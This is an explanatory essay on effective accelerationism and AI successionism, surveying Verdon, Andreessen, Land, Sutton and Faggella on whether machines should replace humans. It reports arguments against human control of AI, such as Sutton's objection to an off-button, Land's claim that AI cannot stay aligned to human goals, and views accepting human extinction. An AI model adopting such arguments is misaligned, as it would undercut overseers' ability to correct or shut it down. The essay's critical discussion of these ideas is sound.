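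By 2026 he was making the same accusation against his opponents. He told Manifold, apparently in earnest, that the heads of AI companies had used the doomer "cult" to recruit very clever people, and that anyone in the Berkeley scene who changed their mind risked being "excommunicated". How much members would lose socially by leaving is a fair test of whether a group is a cult, and the answer may vary within e/acc too. A programmer who knows other adherents only online can leave easily, but a founder whose investors and friends all use the tag might hesitate.

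### Revering a process and obeying a machine

The god in Verdon's post is a process that, on his account, had already produced bacteria, brains and companies before anyone built a computer. Machines are only a conduit for it, so "Ihr Gott ist die KI" ("Their god is AI"), the Süddeutsche Zeitung's headline for a November 2023 report about Silicon Valley, doesn't accurately describe his creed. The process works through many machines at once, and none of them has a special claim on anyone's loyalty, just as someone can admire the free market without feeling bound to do what Amazon says.

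Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, filed the paperwork to register a church called Way of the Future with the US tax authorities, as Epstein recounts in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Its stated purpose included the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told Wired in 2017 that what people were going to create "will effectively be a god". Unlike the second law of thermodynamics, such a god could give its worshippers orders once it was built.

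Verdon is also wary of treating any AI system as an authority. He told Fridman that if language models become people's "source of truth", whoever controls the models can control the people. But he wants AI systems to have freedom of speech, and he expects them to make good points about how to steer civilisation. "We should hear them out," he said, which doesn't commit people to following their advice.

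Adherents might find it harder to distinguish the process from the machine if one AI system came to seem like the process's best representative. Suppose that for many years a single system had captured more energy, made more discoveries and given better advice than anyone else. Even without considering the system a god, an adherent could then argue that the process is good, that the system is the most reliable guide to advancing it, and that people should therefore do what it says.

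China had a political doctrine of this kind for some three thousand years. Rulers claimed the Mandate of Heaven, and because there was seldom any explicit message from Heaven, people treated a dynasty's success as evidence that it had the mandate. Reverence for something remote and impersonal gave them a reason to obey a particular emperor. A creed that measures progress by energy and intelligence could lead people to favour a particular machine in the same way, though perhaps only while it succeeded, since a failing dynasty lost its mandate.

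Verdon would dispute the premise that one system knows best. He told Manifold that a central intelligence, however smart, has "only so many samples from its environment". He had made a related point to Fridman when he refused to estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. In a chaotic system, a small error $\delta_0$ in what we know today grows exponentially, at a rate $\lambda$ called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some limit $\Delta$, it lasts for a time

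$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If errors double every year, a machine that measured the world 1,000 times more accurately than we do could predict only about ten years further ahead. That is a good reason to distrust a machine's claims about what the universe wants for the next thousand years, but a weaker reason to ignore its advice about next month, which only has to be better than the alternatives.

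Verdon's commitment to competition is the better safeguard. He regards rule by a single AI as a nightmare, so he has a reason to refuse obedience even to the best one. But reverence for the "thermo god" does not by itself rule out favouring one machine. An adherent could keep the reverence and drop the commitment to competition, especially if they agreed with roon that a single replicator might take nearly everything.

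Verdon has distinguished between the idea and its representative, even when he admired that person. Just after crediting Musk with the e/acc gospel, he said on Manifold that he wanted Musk to have competitors because there can't be only one player.

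## What have its leaders said about machines replacing humans?

Verdon doesn't want any single machine to rule, but he could still be content for machines in general to replace people as the leading form of intelligence. If that happened, humans might live comfortably beside cleverer machines, merge with them through implants or by copying their minds into computers, or die out. E/acc's leaders have touched on all these outcomes since 2022, and they don't always make clear which one they mean.

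### From the launch to the first debates

The early reactions from May 2022 that The New Atlantis quotes are about the label and the people using it. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword", and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the people involved "absolutely bonkers".

The founders addressed replacement that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is the material a mind runs on, such as neurons or silicon. They contrasted this position with transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings with technology, for example by lengthening their lives or sharpening their memories. The founders see no reason to start from the human body, as transhumanists do even if they end up far from it.

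Some of the leaders were "post-humanists", though they name only Beff as one. This group went further, saying that intelligence would have to move to non-biological materials to spread to the stars, and that working on this directly was one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

These lines don't amount to a plan for human extinction, since having no allegiance to a group doesn't mean wishing it harm. The remark about the stars is a plausible practical claim about travel. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, reaching the nearest star would take more than 40 years, and human passengers would need air, food and shielding throughout. The founders don't say what would happen to the people who stay on Earth. Another line in the notes is more ominous. The founders expect higher forms of intelligence to be "naturally statistically favored" because these are better at finding resources, and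 they don't say what becomes of the lower forms.

Bayeslord co-wrote the notes and so presumably shares the lack of allegiance, but may not share Beff's post-humanism. In 2023 the pair debated AI safety for more than two hours in Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. The episode's chapter list includes transhumanism, "equanimity amidst the singularity", and about nine minutes on whether people today are in the position of the Neanderthals before modern humans. The list doesn't include the founders' answers, but the Neanderthals died out, so by then the founders had evidently faced the question of whether humans might die out too.

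### Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, October 2023) describes a future full of people. Andreessen argues that societies must grow or die, and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He thinks populations are falling in developed countries and resources have sharp limits, so he relies on technology. He borrows Nick Land's term for the combination of technology and markets, the "techno-capital machine", but he is confident that it benefits people, writing "It serves us" and "All the machines work for us."

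Andreessen expects intelligence to rise as more clever people join the world economy, as people and machines combine in companies and networks, and as AI improves both the machines and their users. He believes in "augmented" intelligence, meaning people with better tools, just as much as in artificial intelligence. He says slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. He also says a campaign against technology has run for sixty years under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics".

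Andreessen sees more people as the final reward. Following the economist Julian Simon, he calls people the "ultimate resource" because they have ideas. He thinks the world's population could easily reach 50 billion and then grow further on other planets, and he counts depopulation among his enemies. Jones (2023), reporting on the essay for Fortune, concluded that he believes in the power of humans and their innovations. He also adapts a line by the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti about poetry making the forces of the unknown bow before man, replacing poetry with technology.

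His sums about energy are also sums about people. If $N$ people each use power $e$, the total is

$$P = Ne.$$

Andreessen wants both $N$ and $e$ to rise. A world without people scores zero by this measure, but any power its machines used would still count on the Kardashev scale.

The two ways of counting could still conflict. Andreessen proposes raising everyone to the energy use of rich countries and then multiplying that by 1,000. An American uses about 10 kilowatts, so at 1,000 times that rate, eight billion people would use $8 \times 10^{16}$ watts, about two-thirds of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Nearly all of it would become heat, which would warm the planet by tens of degrees if people used the energy on the ground. Growth on that scale would have to happen mostly in space, where machines cope much better than people. Andreessen expects people to go there too, but he doesn't discuss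 what to do if growth is faster without them.

He also says that people will "always be the masters of technology", which expresses confidence more than it makes an argument. His argument about work relies on comparative advantage, the theory that people can gain from trade even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 50 meals in an hour, while a person can produce one design or two meals. To make one meal, the AI system gives up two designs, while the person gives up only half a design. Both sides gain if the person cooks meals and trades them for the AI system's designs.

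Andreessen concludes that a free market guarantees high employment at any level of technology, but the theory doesn't guarantee good pay. If companies can buy unlimited AI time at ten cents an hour, and a machine-cooked meal therefore costs a fifth of a cent, nobody will pay a person who cooks two meals an hour more than two-fifths of a cent an hour. Andreessen would reply that prices will fall too, so small wages will buy a great deal. That may hold for designs and meals, but people also need land and energy, and owners of AI systems would bid for both. People could therefore lose their place in the economy even if every machine obeyed its owner.

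Andreessen's public message hasn't changed much. In January 2026 his firm reissued a podcast in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed his essay, and still presented the essay as a case for growth, progress and abundance. His list of "patron saints" includes Land and the founders of e/acc, but this is weak evidence that he shares their indifference to the human form, because the list also includes Andy Warhol and Ada Lovelace, and nobody could agree with everyone on it.

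### Verdon's answers from 2023 to 2026

In December 2023 Lex Fridman asked Verdon on his podcast whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon said that "we may dilute ourselves", since many workers might be AI systems, but that people who combined with AI would become much more prosperous. He thought humans would most likely augment themselves, as they already do with phones. He said these humans would coexist with AI that has no link to biology. He also felt a responsibility to the additional humans whom a larger civilisation could support, which is close to Andreessen's hope.

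Fridman then raised an argument by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection favours AI systems over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon agreed that selection was at work but said that people were doing the selecting, because companies keep running the AI models that customers find useful, much as people once turned wolves into friendly dogs. He added that humans and AI make a powerful combination, and that it wasn't clear to him that pure AI would beat it.

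The comparison with dogs works only as long as people choose which AI systems to keep, as breeders do with dogs. If AI systems start choosing which other AI systems to buy and run, usefulness to humans will matter less. Chess is a discouraging precedent for combining humans with machines. For some years a strong player with a computer could beat a computer alone, but the programs have since improved so much that a human partner adds little. Verdon also told Fridman that the world will converge on whatever arrangement produces the most growth. If that's true, humans and machines will coexist only if coexistence produces more growth than the alternatives.

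He continued the argument in 2024 with another opponent, Connor Leahy, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. The podcast introduces Leahy as the world's second-most famous AI doomer. They clashed over AI policy, human values and how to steer humanity.

Verdon gave his fullest answer in a July 2026 interview with Manifold. Hsu raised the objection of someone who is attached to the human "ape body" and believes nothing could make up for the disappearance of humans. Verdon said he understood, but that people who stay biological and unchanging will "progressively become low fitness and die out". Others could stay biological but change quickly, perhaps with machines guiding changes to their genes, or merge with machines through wearable devices and implants. He said purely synthetic life, "completely unanchored from humans", will also exist. He expects some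 people or machines to take each path, and said, "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening."

Verdon can be at peace with these futures without wanting them. His reason was that nobody can prevent them, and he said he hoped for a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor machines live as parasites on the other. Still, one of the futures he accepts ends in the extinction of unmodified humans. He expects them to gradually die out as others outcompete them, and he doesn't call for anyone to kill them.

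When Hsu brought up again the people who would veto any future without the "ape-like thing", Verdon answered that humans will change anyway, because our genes would drift even if we shut down every machine. That's true, but a child is born with only about 70 new mutations among some six billion letters of DNA. With change this slow, each generation still resembles its parents and can raise its own children. Someone can accept that and still object to machines replacing people within a century.

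He was also more enthusiastic about biology than a reader of the 2022 notes might expect. He called the biological substrate "totally underexplored" and pointed out that a human brain runs on 20 watts. He suggested that people might redesign their genes to live well on Mars, which would be kinder than letting natural selection do it through millions of early deaths. He advised anyone who believes in biology to accelerate that as well.

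### Three positions and who holds them

Andreessen holds that AI exists to make human life more abundant. In his manifesto, he presents machines as tools and measures success by how many people there are and how well they live. He and Verdon expect people to combine with machines, but Andreessen never suggests that machines might replace humans.

Verdon says he wants humans and machines to merge or coexist, and he expects that they will. He also considers replacement acceptable, in the limited sense that he doesn't treat the possible end of unmodified humanity as a reason to stop. These views are compatible, because he can want and expect an outcome without promising it. But they explain why some of his answers can sound reassuring and others chilling.

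Bayeslord's position is less certain than Verdon's, and many investors and programmers who put "e/acc" in their profiles have taken no position. In 2023 surveys, perhaps 15% of people with the tag said they would accept human extinction. Respondents were self-selected, but the results suggest that most people who use the label want humans to survive.

Verdon's emphasis has changed. In 2022 he and Bayeslord called it counter-productive to stay "perpetually anchored to the human form", and the only future they described in any detail was non-biological. By the end of 2023 he was predicting that people would augment themselves, and in 2026 he recommended genetic improvement to those who want to remain biological. His audience had changed too. He wrote the notes under a pseudonym for people who already followed him, while the Manifold interview was for a documentary aimed at the general public,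 and by then he had a company to represent. He still refuses to let preserving the human form block progress, and the later interviews add human-friendly options to his earlier view without withdrawing any of it.

### Is e/acc a programme for extinction?

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* makes that charge most bluntly. It argues that anyone who takes artificial general intelligence seriously, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, must see that accelerating it means accelerating "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". It divides the accelerationists its author has questioned into two groups. The naive optimists say that technology has always been good for people and show little curiosity about why. The "honest extinctionists" think technology served humans well because humans had a monopoly on intelligence, and that this will end when machines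 become more intelligent.

That explanation seriously weakens Andreessen's case for optimism, which relies heavily on the past three centuries. A steam engine could replace a weaver's muscles but could not decide what to weave or whom to hire. The good record of such machines is therefore weak evidence about machines that can make those decisions.

But Palladium's author moves too quickly from what acceleration would cause to what accelerationists want. He assumes that general AI, if possible, is deadly, which most people in the movement deny. They may be badly mistaken, but that wouldn't mean they want people to die. He concedes that e/acc as a whole isn't explicit or clear-minded about extinction, and his evidence comes from his own conversations, which don't show how many people belong to each group.

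Verdon's defenders point out that the founders said they cared about consciousness, so by their own standard a future with less of it would be worse, and killing eight billion conscious people would be terrible. They also describe e/acc as a theory of alignment by default, in which accelerating AI won't lead to murder if markets reward AI systems that do what people want. They take having no allegiance to biology to mean that if an asteroid wiped out humanity, it would be better for conscious machines to survive than for nothing to survive, a view many people who love humanity could share.

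This is a good defence against the charge that Verdon wants people dead. It's less successful if humans and machines compete for the same energy. Suppose a unit of energy supports conscious life of value $v_h$ when people use it and $v_m$ when machines do. With a fixed supply $E = E_h + E_m$, the total value is

$$V = v_h E_h + v_m E_m.$$

If $v_m$ is even slightly larger than $v_h$, the total is highest when machines get everything. Losing the humans lowers the total, but the additional machines raise it by more.

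This could follow from Verdon's own figures. He guessed that a leading AI model such as Anthropic's Mythos needs about a megawatt, against 20 watts for a brain, so biology is far more efficient for now. He hopes to make AI 10,000 times more efficient, which would bring a megawatt down to 100 watts. A person uses about 2,500 watts on average, counting heating, transport and everything else. If a 100-watt machine were conscious and its experience were worth as much as a person's, the energy that now supports one human could support 25 machines. A defender can avoid the conclusion by saying that people have rights or that variety is valuable in itself, but neither claim follows from the goal of maximising consciousness.

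### Substrate independence

In their notes, the founders recommend that life should "acquire substrate-independence", treating it as a technology. Their project also depends on a philosophical claim of the same name, that minds and whatever is valuable in them don't depend on being made of biological material. If that claim is false, moving intelligence to silicon would lose what the founders want to spread through space.

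The usual argument for the claim is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person would keep talking and behaving as before, and it's hard to say at which chip the experience would stop. Verdon argued more briefly, telling Manifold that he is a materialist and that an accurate enough simulation of a brain captures it, though he said how much detail the simulation would need is a "big question".

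Materialism alone doesn't settle this. Digestion is a material process, yet a computer simulation of a stomach digests nothing, while a computer that simulates addition does add. Thinking might resemble addition while feeling resembles digestion, and nobody has a test that would tell us whether this is so. The argument about neurons is stronger, but it concerns chips that copy the brain's structure piece by piece. Someone could accept it and still doubt that a language model, which has a very different structure, feels anything.

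Even if silicon minds could matter as much as human ones, it wouldn't follow that we should be willing to exchange one for the other. Two sisters matter equally, but that is no reason to let one die because the other is flourishing. The founders need substrate independence to show that machines can have valuable lives, but showing that human survival doesn't matter would require the much stronger claim that only the total amount of intelligence or consciousness counts.

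### The comparison with geocentrism

The founders wrote in 2022 that people will one day look back on human-centred morality as they now look back on geocentrism, the belief that everything revolves around the Earth. Verdon expanded on the comparison when talking to Fridman, saying that human intelligence is one point in a very large space of possible intelligences. He gave the example of quantum computers, which can represent physical systems that no brain could represent efficiently.

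The comparison is convincing as a claim about intelligence, since nothing in nature suggests that the human brain is the best possible thinking device or the standard for all others. It fails, as Verdon's appeal to Galileo did, when the founders apply it to *value*. A father who puts his daughter first is not mistaken about her place in the universe, and learning that there are billions of other children gives him no reason not to love her.

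Verdon's own illustration depends on caring about humans. He told Fridman that people survived losing their central place in the universe and gained from it, since they now have satellites that warn them of solar flares. That is a benefit to human wellbeing, and he could hardly have used astronomy to reassure people if it had led to human extinction.

A better version of the argument would leave out the astronomy and say that favouring one's own species is a prejudice, like favouring one's own race. Philosophers call this speciesism, and many use the idea to argue that animals deserve more protection. But correcting the prejudice means including those who were left out, so a person who gives up speciesism has reason to treat a conscious machine well and no less reason than before to protect humans.

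The Palladium essay offers a different reply, based on the accelerationists' own belief in competition. It argues that life succeeds by dividing itself into units small enough to act for their own benefit, and that anything which devotes its resources to a grand collective goal loses to rivals that look after themselves. If that's right, humans who serve intelligence in general at their own expense are making a mistake that evolution selects against. I doubt that this works as a moral argument, because what wins in evolution needn't be good. But Verdon would find it hard to dismiss, because he tells people to accelerate for the sake of their own families and companies.

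### Earlier species and their successors

The founders also used their point about "evolutionary forks" to argue that people shouldn't fear machines, since we owe our existence to earlier species that didn't fear their successors.

In this argument, a benefit to the successors counts as a reason for their predecessors to accept being replaced. We are glad that our ancestors evolved, but the creatures that lost out gained nothing from what humans later built. Mammals might never have flourished without the asteroid that helped wipe out most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, but that gave the dinosaurs no reason to welcome it. Verdon told Manifold that an accelerated civilisation would have the technology to protect itself from asteroids, although by the reasoning of 2022 this would obstruct whatever might have evolved after an impact.

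A fork also differs from a replacement because both branches may survive, as wolves have alongside dogs. If one branch disappears, part of it may live on in the other. The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, but they had children with modern humans, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa still get around 2% of their DNA from them. Machines wouldn't inherit our genes, though they might inherit our books and some of our values, but only if somebody made sure of it. A species that had never worried about its successors wouldn't do that.

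The founders could reply that parents accept that their children will outlive them and live differently. Most of us think a mother would be wrong to try to prevent this. But parents spend years raising their children, and they don't expect the children to starve them. The comparison therefore supports taking care over which successors we create and how they treat us, which is mostly what people who fear this kind of replacement are asking for.

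The notes describe the alternative as keeping humanity in "a static equilibrium", which makes it look worse than it is. Verdon's later list includes people who stay biological and change quickly, so by his own account humanity can keep changing without handing over to machines.

### Would unconscious machines lose?

If machines that felt nothing replaced humanity, even someone who cares only about consciousness should regard it as a catastrophe, because nobody would be there to enjoy what the machines built. The founders answer that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious machines.

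This assumes that consciousness does something useful which no unconscious mechanism could do as efficiently. There is a reasonable case that consciousness is useful, since humans evolved to be conscious and evolution seldom maintains a complicated trait that does nothing. Perhaps being aware of one's own thoughts helps with planning or learning from a single mistake.

But engineers don't have to work with neurons, as evolution did. Birds evolved feathers because feathers helped them fly, but aeroplanes have no feathers and fly faster than any bird. Chess programs beat every human player, and few people think they feel anything when they win. If consciousness uses energy and engineers can get the same results from unconscious machines, competition will favour those machines. The founders offer no experiment or calculation to show that it would favour conscious ones instead.

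Their argument is also hard to reconcile with their claim that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. If that claim is right, highly intelligent zombies can't exist, so conscious beings would have none to outcompete. If such zombies can exist, scale isn't enough to produce consciousness, and the founders have to explain what else produces it and why competition would select for it.

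A small disadvantage can take a long time to show, and zombies that came first could eliminate humans and any conscious machines before it did. Even if conscious machines won, they wouldn't necessarily be happy. Pain is a conscious state, and Verdon himself regards it as a signal that helps creatures survive, so competition might fill the galaxy with miserable conscious machines.

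## How does it differ from movements that openly want AI to succeed humanity?

Verdon accepts that unmodified humans may die out, but he hopes for coexistence. Successionists think that AI *should* inherit the world, even if that means human extinction. Nick Land, whose accelerationism e/acc is partly named after, predicts the end of humanity and considers it irrelevant whether that would be good.

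### Nick Land's runaway circuit

Land taught philosophy at Warwick University, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. The group mixed French theory with science fiction and rave music. Land left academia in the late 1990s after a breakdown and later reappeared in Shanghai as an opponent of democracy. Vincent Lê, who has written a book about him, argues in *The no-human future* (2026), an essay for Aeon, that throughout these changes Land has wanted to attack the belief that reality revolves around human beings. Around 1988 Land thought a revolt against capitalism was the best way to do this, but by 1993 he had decided that capitalism itself would do it better. White supremacists who hope to start a race war also use the word "accelerationism", but Lê treats their creed as separate.

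Land's 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts with two kinds of feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, which corrects any drift from a set temperature. Capitalism runs on positive feedback, because trade pays for industry and industry makes more goods to trade. The loop has no purpose except its own growth, and Land calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master".

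Competition could explain how people lose control of such a loop. Lê, in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, describes how rivalry forces producers to spend most of their profits on better equipment and little on themselves, so that the means of production become the goal. Suppose a firm's capital $K$ earns a return $r$, and its owners consume a share $c$ of the profits. The capital grows at

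$$\frac{dK}{dt} = r(1-c)K.$$

Suppose two firms of equal size both earn 10% a year. If the first firm's owners consume 60% of the profits, it grows by 4% a year, and if the second's consume 10%, it grows by 9%. After 50 years the second firm is about ten times as large. A firm that spent nothing on human beings would grow faster still. No firm has been able to do that, because workers have to eat, but full automation would remove the need for workers.

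The equation leaves out customers and governments. Firms can sell to other firms, so human customers might not be essential, but a government can tax the faster firm or forbid what it does. Land takes the possibility of government interference seriously. He told Lê that China was for centuries extremely good at stopping capitalism, and that capitalism started in northern Italy because rival city-states couldn't agree on what they wanted. His prediction therefore depends on continued rivalry between states. He also discussed how politics can matter if capitalism is certain to win. He compared this puzzle to the Calvinist one about free will and predestination, which he called "notoriously unresolved".

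Land doubts that anyone could keep a very intelligent machine pursuing human goals. Many AI safety researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Land has argued that a mind that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete one with some other goal. In *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*, an episode of Manifold, Hsu discusses this question with Matt Southey, an AI safety editor who wrote his doctorate on Land.

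The usual reply is that a mind can improve itself and keep its original goal, as a mother might study medicine to save her child without forgetting the child. Land's best answer is that an AI system that uses resources on human wishes will grow more slowly than a rival that doesn't, because those resources are like the share $c$ that the owners consume. This argument is good where rivals compete freely for the same resources. But if people can choose which systems to run, a system gets its resources by serving them.

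### What e/acc kept and what it dropped

The founders' phrase "technocapital singularity" comes from the first sentence of "Meltdown", a talk that Land gave at Warwick in 1994. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a reprint of a New Yorker report, the Warwick group thought that one kind of self-reinforcing process lay behind genetics, markets and thermodynamics. So the founders had a precedent for trying to explain evolution and capitalism with a single principle, though Land's group didn't derive theirs from the fluctuation theorems.

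E/acc dropped Land's nihilism. The founders want civilisation to produce utility and spread consciousness, whereas Land gives acceleration no aim that people could share. In Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, from October 2025, Land was talking about institutions falling apart when he said that acceleration "isn't progress" and called it a kind of entropy with speed attached. For the founders, entropy is what a growing civilisation gives off as it builds more order.

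They also disagree about what people can do. Verdon wanted an ideology with engineers as its heroes. Land told Sobchak that nobody can command the process and that people can only cooperate with it. The founders similarly talk of following the "will of the universe", but they think engineers' efforts make a difference.

*The no-human future* presents e/acc as a cheerful misreading of Land, in which even the most inhuman, AI-driven capitalism only improves people's lives. This description fits Andreessen, who wrote that people will always be the masters of technology, the opposite of Land's remark about the temporary host. It fits the founders less well, because they disclaimed any allegiance to biology in their 2022 notes, which are closer to Land than Andreessen's manifesto is.

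E/acc's proponents keep their distance from Land, according to the abstract of Breland's *merchants of death*. Land's far-right views are one obvious reason. Andreessen is an exception: Kritik Bakis reports that he has called Land his "favorite philosopher". He can admire Land's account of capitalism without sharing his conclusion, but the manifesto promises human abundance and doesn't explain why that conclusion would be wrong.

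Land's comments on other accelerationists suggest how he would regard e/acc. He told Lê about some communists who want to speed capitalism up because they expect it to abolish work and free everyone. Land doubts that it will, but said that if they recommend acceleration, "then I'm your brother". By the same test, he would count the e/accs as allies, however wrong he thinks they are about where acceleration leads.

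Land met some of Silicon Valley's accelerationists in early 2026 at a San Francisco party attended by employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he was thrilled with what people there were building. The musician Grimes asked him whether machines could be directed towards human ends or would just eat the universe. Kritik Bakis reports that he said AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful. This closely resembles the engineered consent that Verdon fears, but Land didn't seem troubled by it.

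### From Moravec to Sutton

Successionism is much older than e/acc. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for it in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated that a computer would need about ten trillion calculations a second to match a human brain, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach that speed by 2030. He thought robots would work for people at first and then, like grown children, seek their own fortunes while humanity faded away. He didn't consider this a tragedy, because the robots would carry on human culture and could remember their makers in detail.

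Moravec also described a way for individuals to join the robots. A robot surgeon would replace a patient's brain with a simulation, layer by layer, while the patient stayed awake. Tech Policy Press' *digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* distinguishes people uploading themselves from replacement by AI systems that were never human. It argues that uploading can't work, because a copied self would be in two places at once and selves can't be duplicated. If that is right, people who expect to live on inside computers would die like everyone else. Moravec's gradual procedure is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the patient never exists in two places at once.

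Google co-founder Larry Page defended AI succession in an argument with Elon Musk in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* takes the story from the physicist Max Tegmark, who recalled Page saying at Musk's birthday party that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism". The story comes from Tegmark and Musk, so it is better evidence that the argument happened than of exactly what Page believes.

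Musk's position has become less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. In October 2026 he used the comparison to describe success instead of a fear, posting that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition" for a boot loader. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) notes that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying. A boot loader can succeed and remain in use, so it's unclear from the post whether Musk expects humans to survive.

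The most eminent successionist is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. He has argued in interviews that nobody is in a position to decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents tend to gain resources and power. He concludes that succession by AI, or by AI-enhanced people, is inevitable.

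It is uncertain whether greater intelligence leads to greater power. Humans dominate other animals, but the cleverest people seldom rule. Governments have also sometimes limited a dangerous technology without a world authority, as with the ban on biological weapons, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it. Sutton may well be right that stopping AI is hard, but his premises don't show that AI will inevitably succeed humanity.

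He also thinks people should welcome their successors. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an excerpt from an October 2025 article, he compares AI systems to children and asks whether any parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. No parent would want that button, but no one needs it either, because a grown child who becomes violent still faces police and courts and can't overpower everyone else. The comparison suits AI systems that are about as powerful as individual people, but it is much less reassuring about systems that could defeat every institution that might restrain them.

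When the interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA". People who want humanity to survive object to people dying, which his answer doesn't address. Few of them are attached to DNA as such, and they wouldn't value a friend less after gene therapy.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, wants humanity to be selective about its successor. He uses "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (Shapiro, 2026), a former believer describes Faggella's view as a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then step aside. Faggella takes his central term, "potentia", from the philosopher Spinoza, and Shapiro loosely translates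 it as the spark of life. It refers to the powers by which living things persist, so it resembles the persistence that Verdon now puts at the centre of his ethics.

Faggella's condition is morally important, but it isn't useful as a standard at present because nobody could certify that an AI had met it. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* considers what would make an AI an acceptable successor, and mentions consciousness, individuality, and an interest in art, science and philosophy. Each is hard to check, especially consciousness. Millions of copies of one language model might form a society or a single hive mind, and an AI might study physics only to build better machines, without any curiosity.

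In September 2025 Faggella organised an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended for Vox and found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest thing in the universe and compared it to a flame. He said that humanity carries the torch for now but may not be its best carrier. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI take the flame if it could carry it much further and experience kinds of bliss that people can't imagine.

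The audience applauded loudly, but its members didn't all want the same thing. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued from the stage that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that he wanted people to merge with AI and then let it control its own evolution. He expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing, so something of the human spirit would live on.

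Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone. She argues that there is no cosmic position from which an impartial judge could find AI more valuable than humanity, and that "we're valuable to us". This objection works well against Faggella's claim of a duty. If people never build the blissful machines, no machine will exist to miss the bliss, whereas the people who would die to make room for them have a great deal to lose.

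Samuel's argument doesn't show that conscious machines would have no value. Their lives would matter to them, and once they existed we would have to consider their interests, as we do with animals. If the argument means that nobody who doesn't yet exist counts, it also excludes the people of a thousand years from now, who can't yet value anything either. Many humanists care whether those people will exist. The argument gives a reason not to sacrifice the living, but explaining why there should be future generations requires some further attachment to humanity.

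Futurism finds a contradiction in successionism, which treats humanity as an expendable stepping stone yet assumes that conscious beings have an important role in the universe. These two ideas can be compatible, because humanity could play an important role and then pass it on to a successor, though humanity might not survive the transition.

### Four questions

Land, Sutton, Faggella and Verdon can sound alike when they dismiss attachment to the human form, but they answer four practical questions differently.

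| | Land | Sutton | Faggella | Verdon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is human extinction acceptable? | He predicts it and sets the moral question aside | Apparently yes | Yes, if the successor is worthy | He accepts it for unmodified humans but hopes for coexistence |
| Must the successor meet a standard? | No, competition selects it | None beyond greater intelligence | Yes, it must have great moral value | No, though he expects competition to favour conscious minds |
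| Should AI follow human wishes? | No, and it couldn't for long | He rejects the assumption that people should control it | For now, but not for ever | Yes, where customers reward it |
| Who should decide? | Nobody can | No central authority | Humanity, through international cooperation | Competing people, companies and machines |

Land goes furthest on the third question. He agreed with Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "strongly analogous", since both try to restrain a self-improving intelligence. Verdon expects markets to produce AI that people find useful, so he can oppose government safety rules and still want a product that does what its user asks.

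The fourth question separates Faggella from the other three. Someone has to judge whether a successor is worthy before it takes over, and have the power to reject it. Faggella has therefore argued for international cooperation and against a reckless race. An e/acc would object that this gives a committee a veto over progress.

Faggella's values also give him a strong reason to be patient. Suppose consciousness could flourish for a billion years, and a delay would raise the chance that our successor is conscious from 50% to 51%. The delay would add ten million years of expected flourishing, which would justify waiting for centuries. A person can therefore want AI to inherit the world and still oppose accelerating it. Someone can also want AI to advance as fast as possible without wanting it to succeed humanity, like a programmer who expects it to cure his mother's cancer.

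### Is Vox right about e/acc?

According to Vox, e/acc has amplified successionism since 2022. The founders' 2022 notes contain good textual evidence of a connection. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people find AI's risks painful to think about, so ideas spread if they ease that pain by making replacement seem desirable, heroic or inevitable. E/acc offers heroism and inevitability, which could make replacement easier to accept even for someone who doesn't want it. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false. A comforting belief that AI will always remain a tool could spread in the same way.

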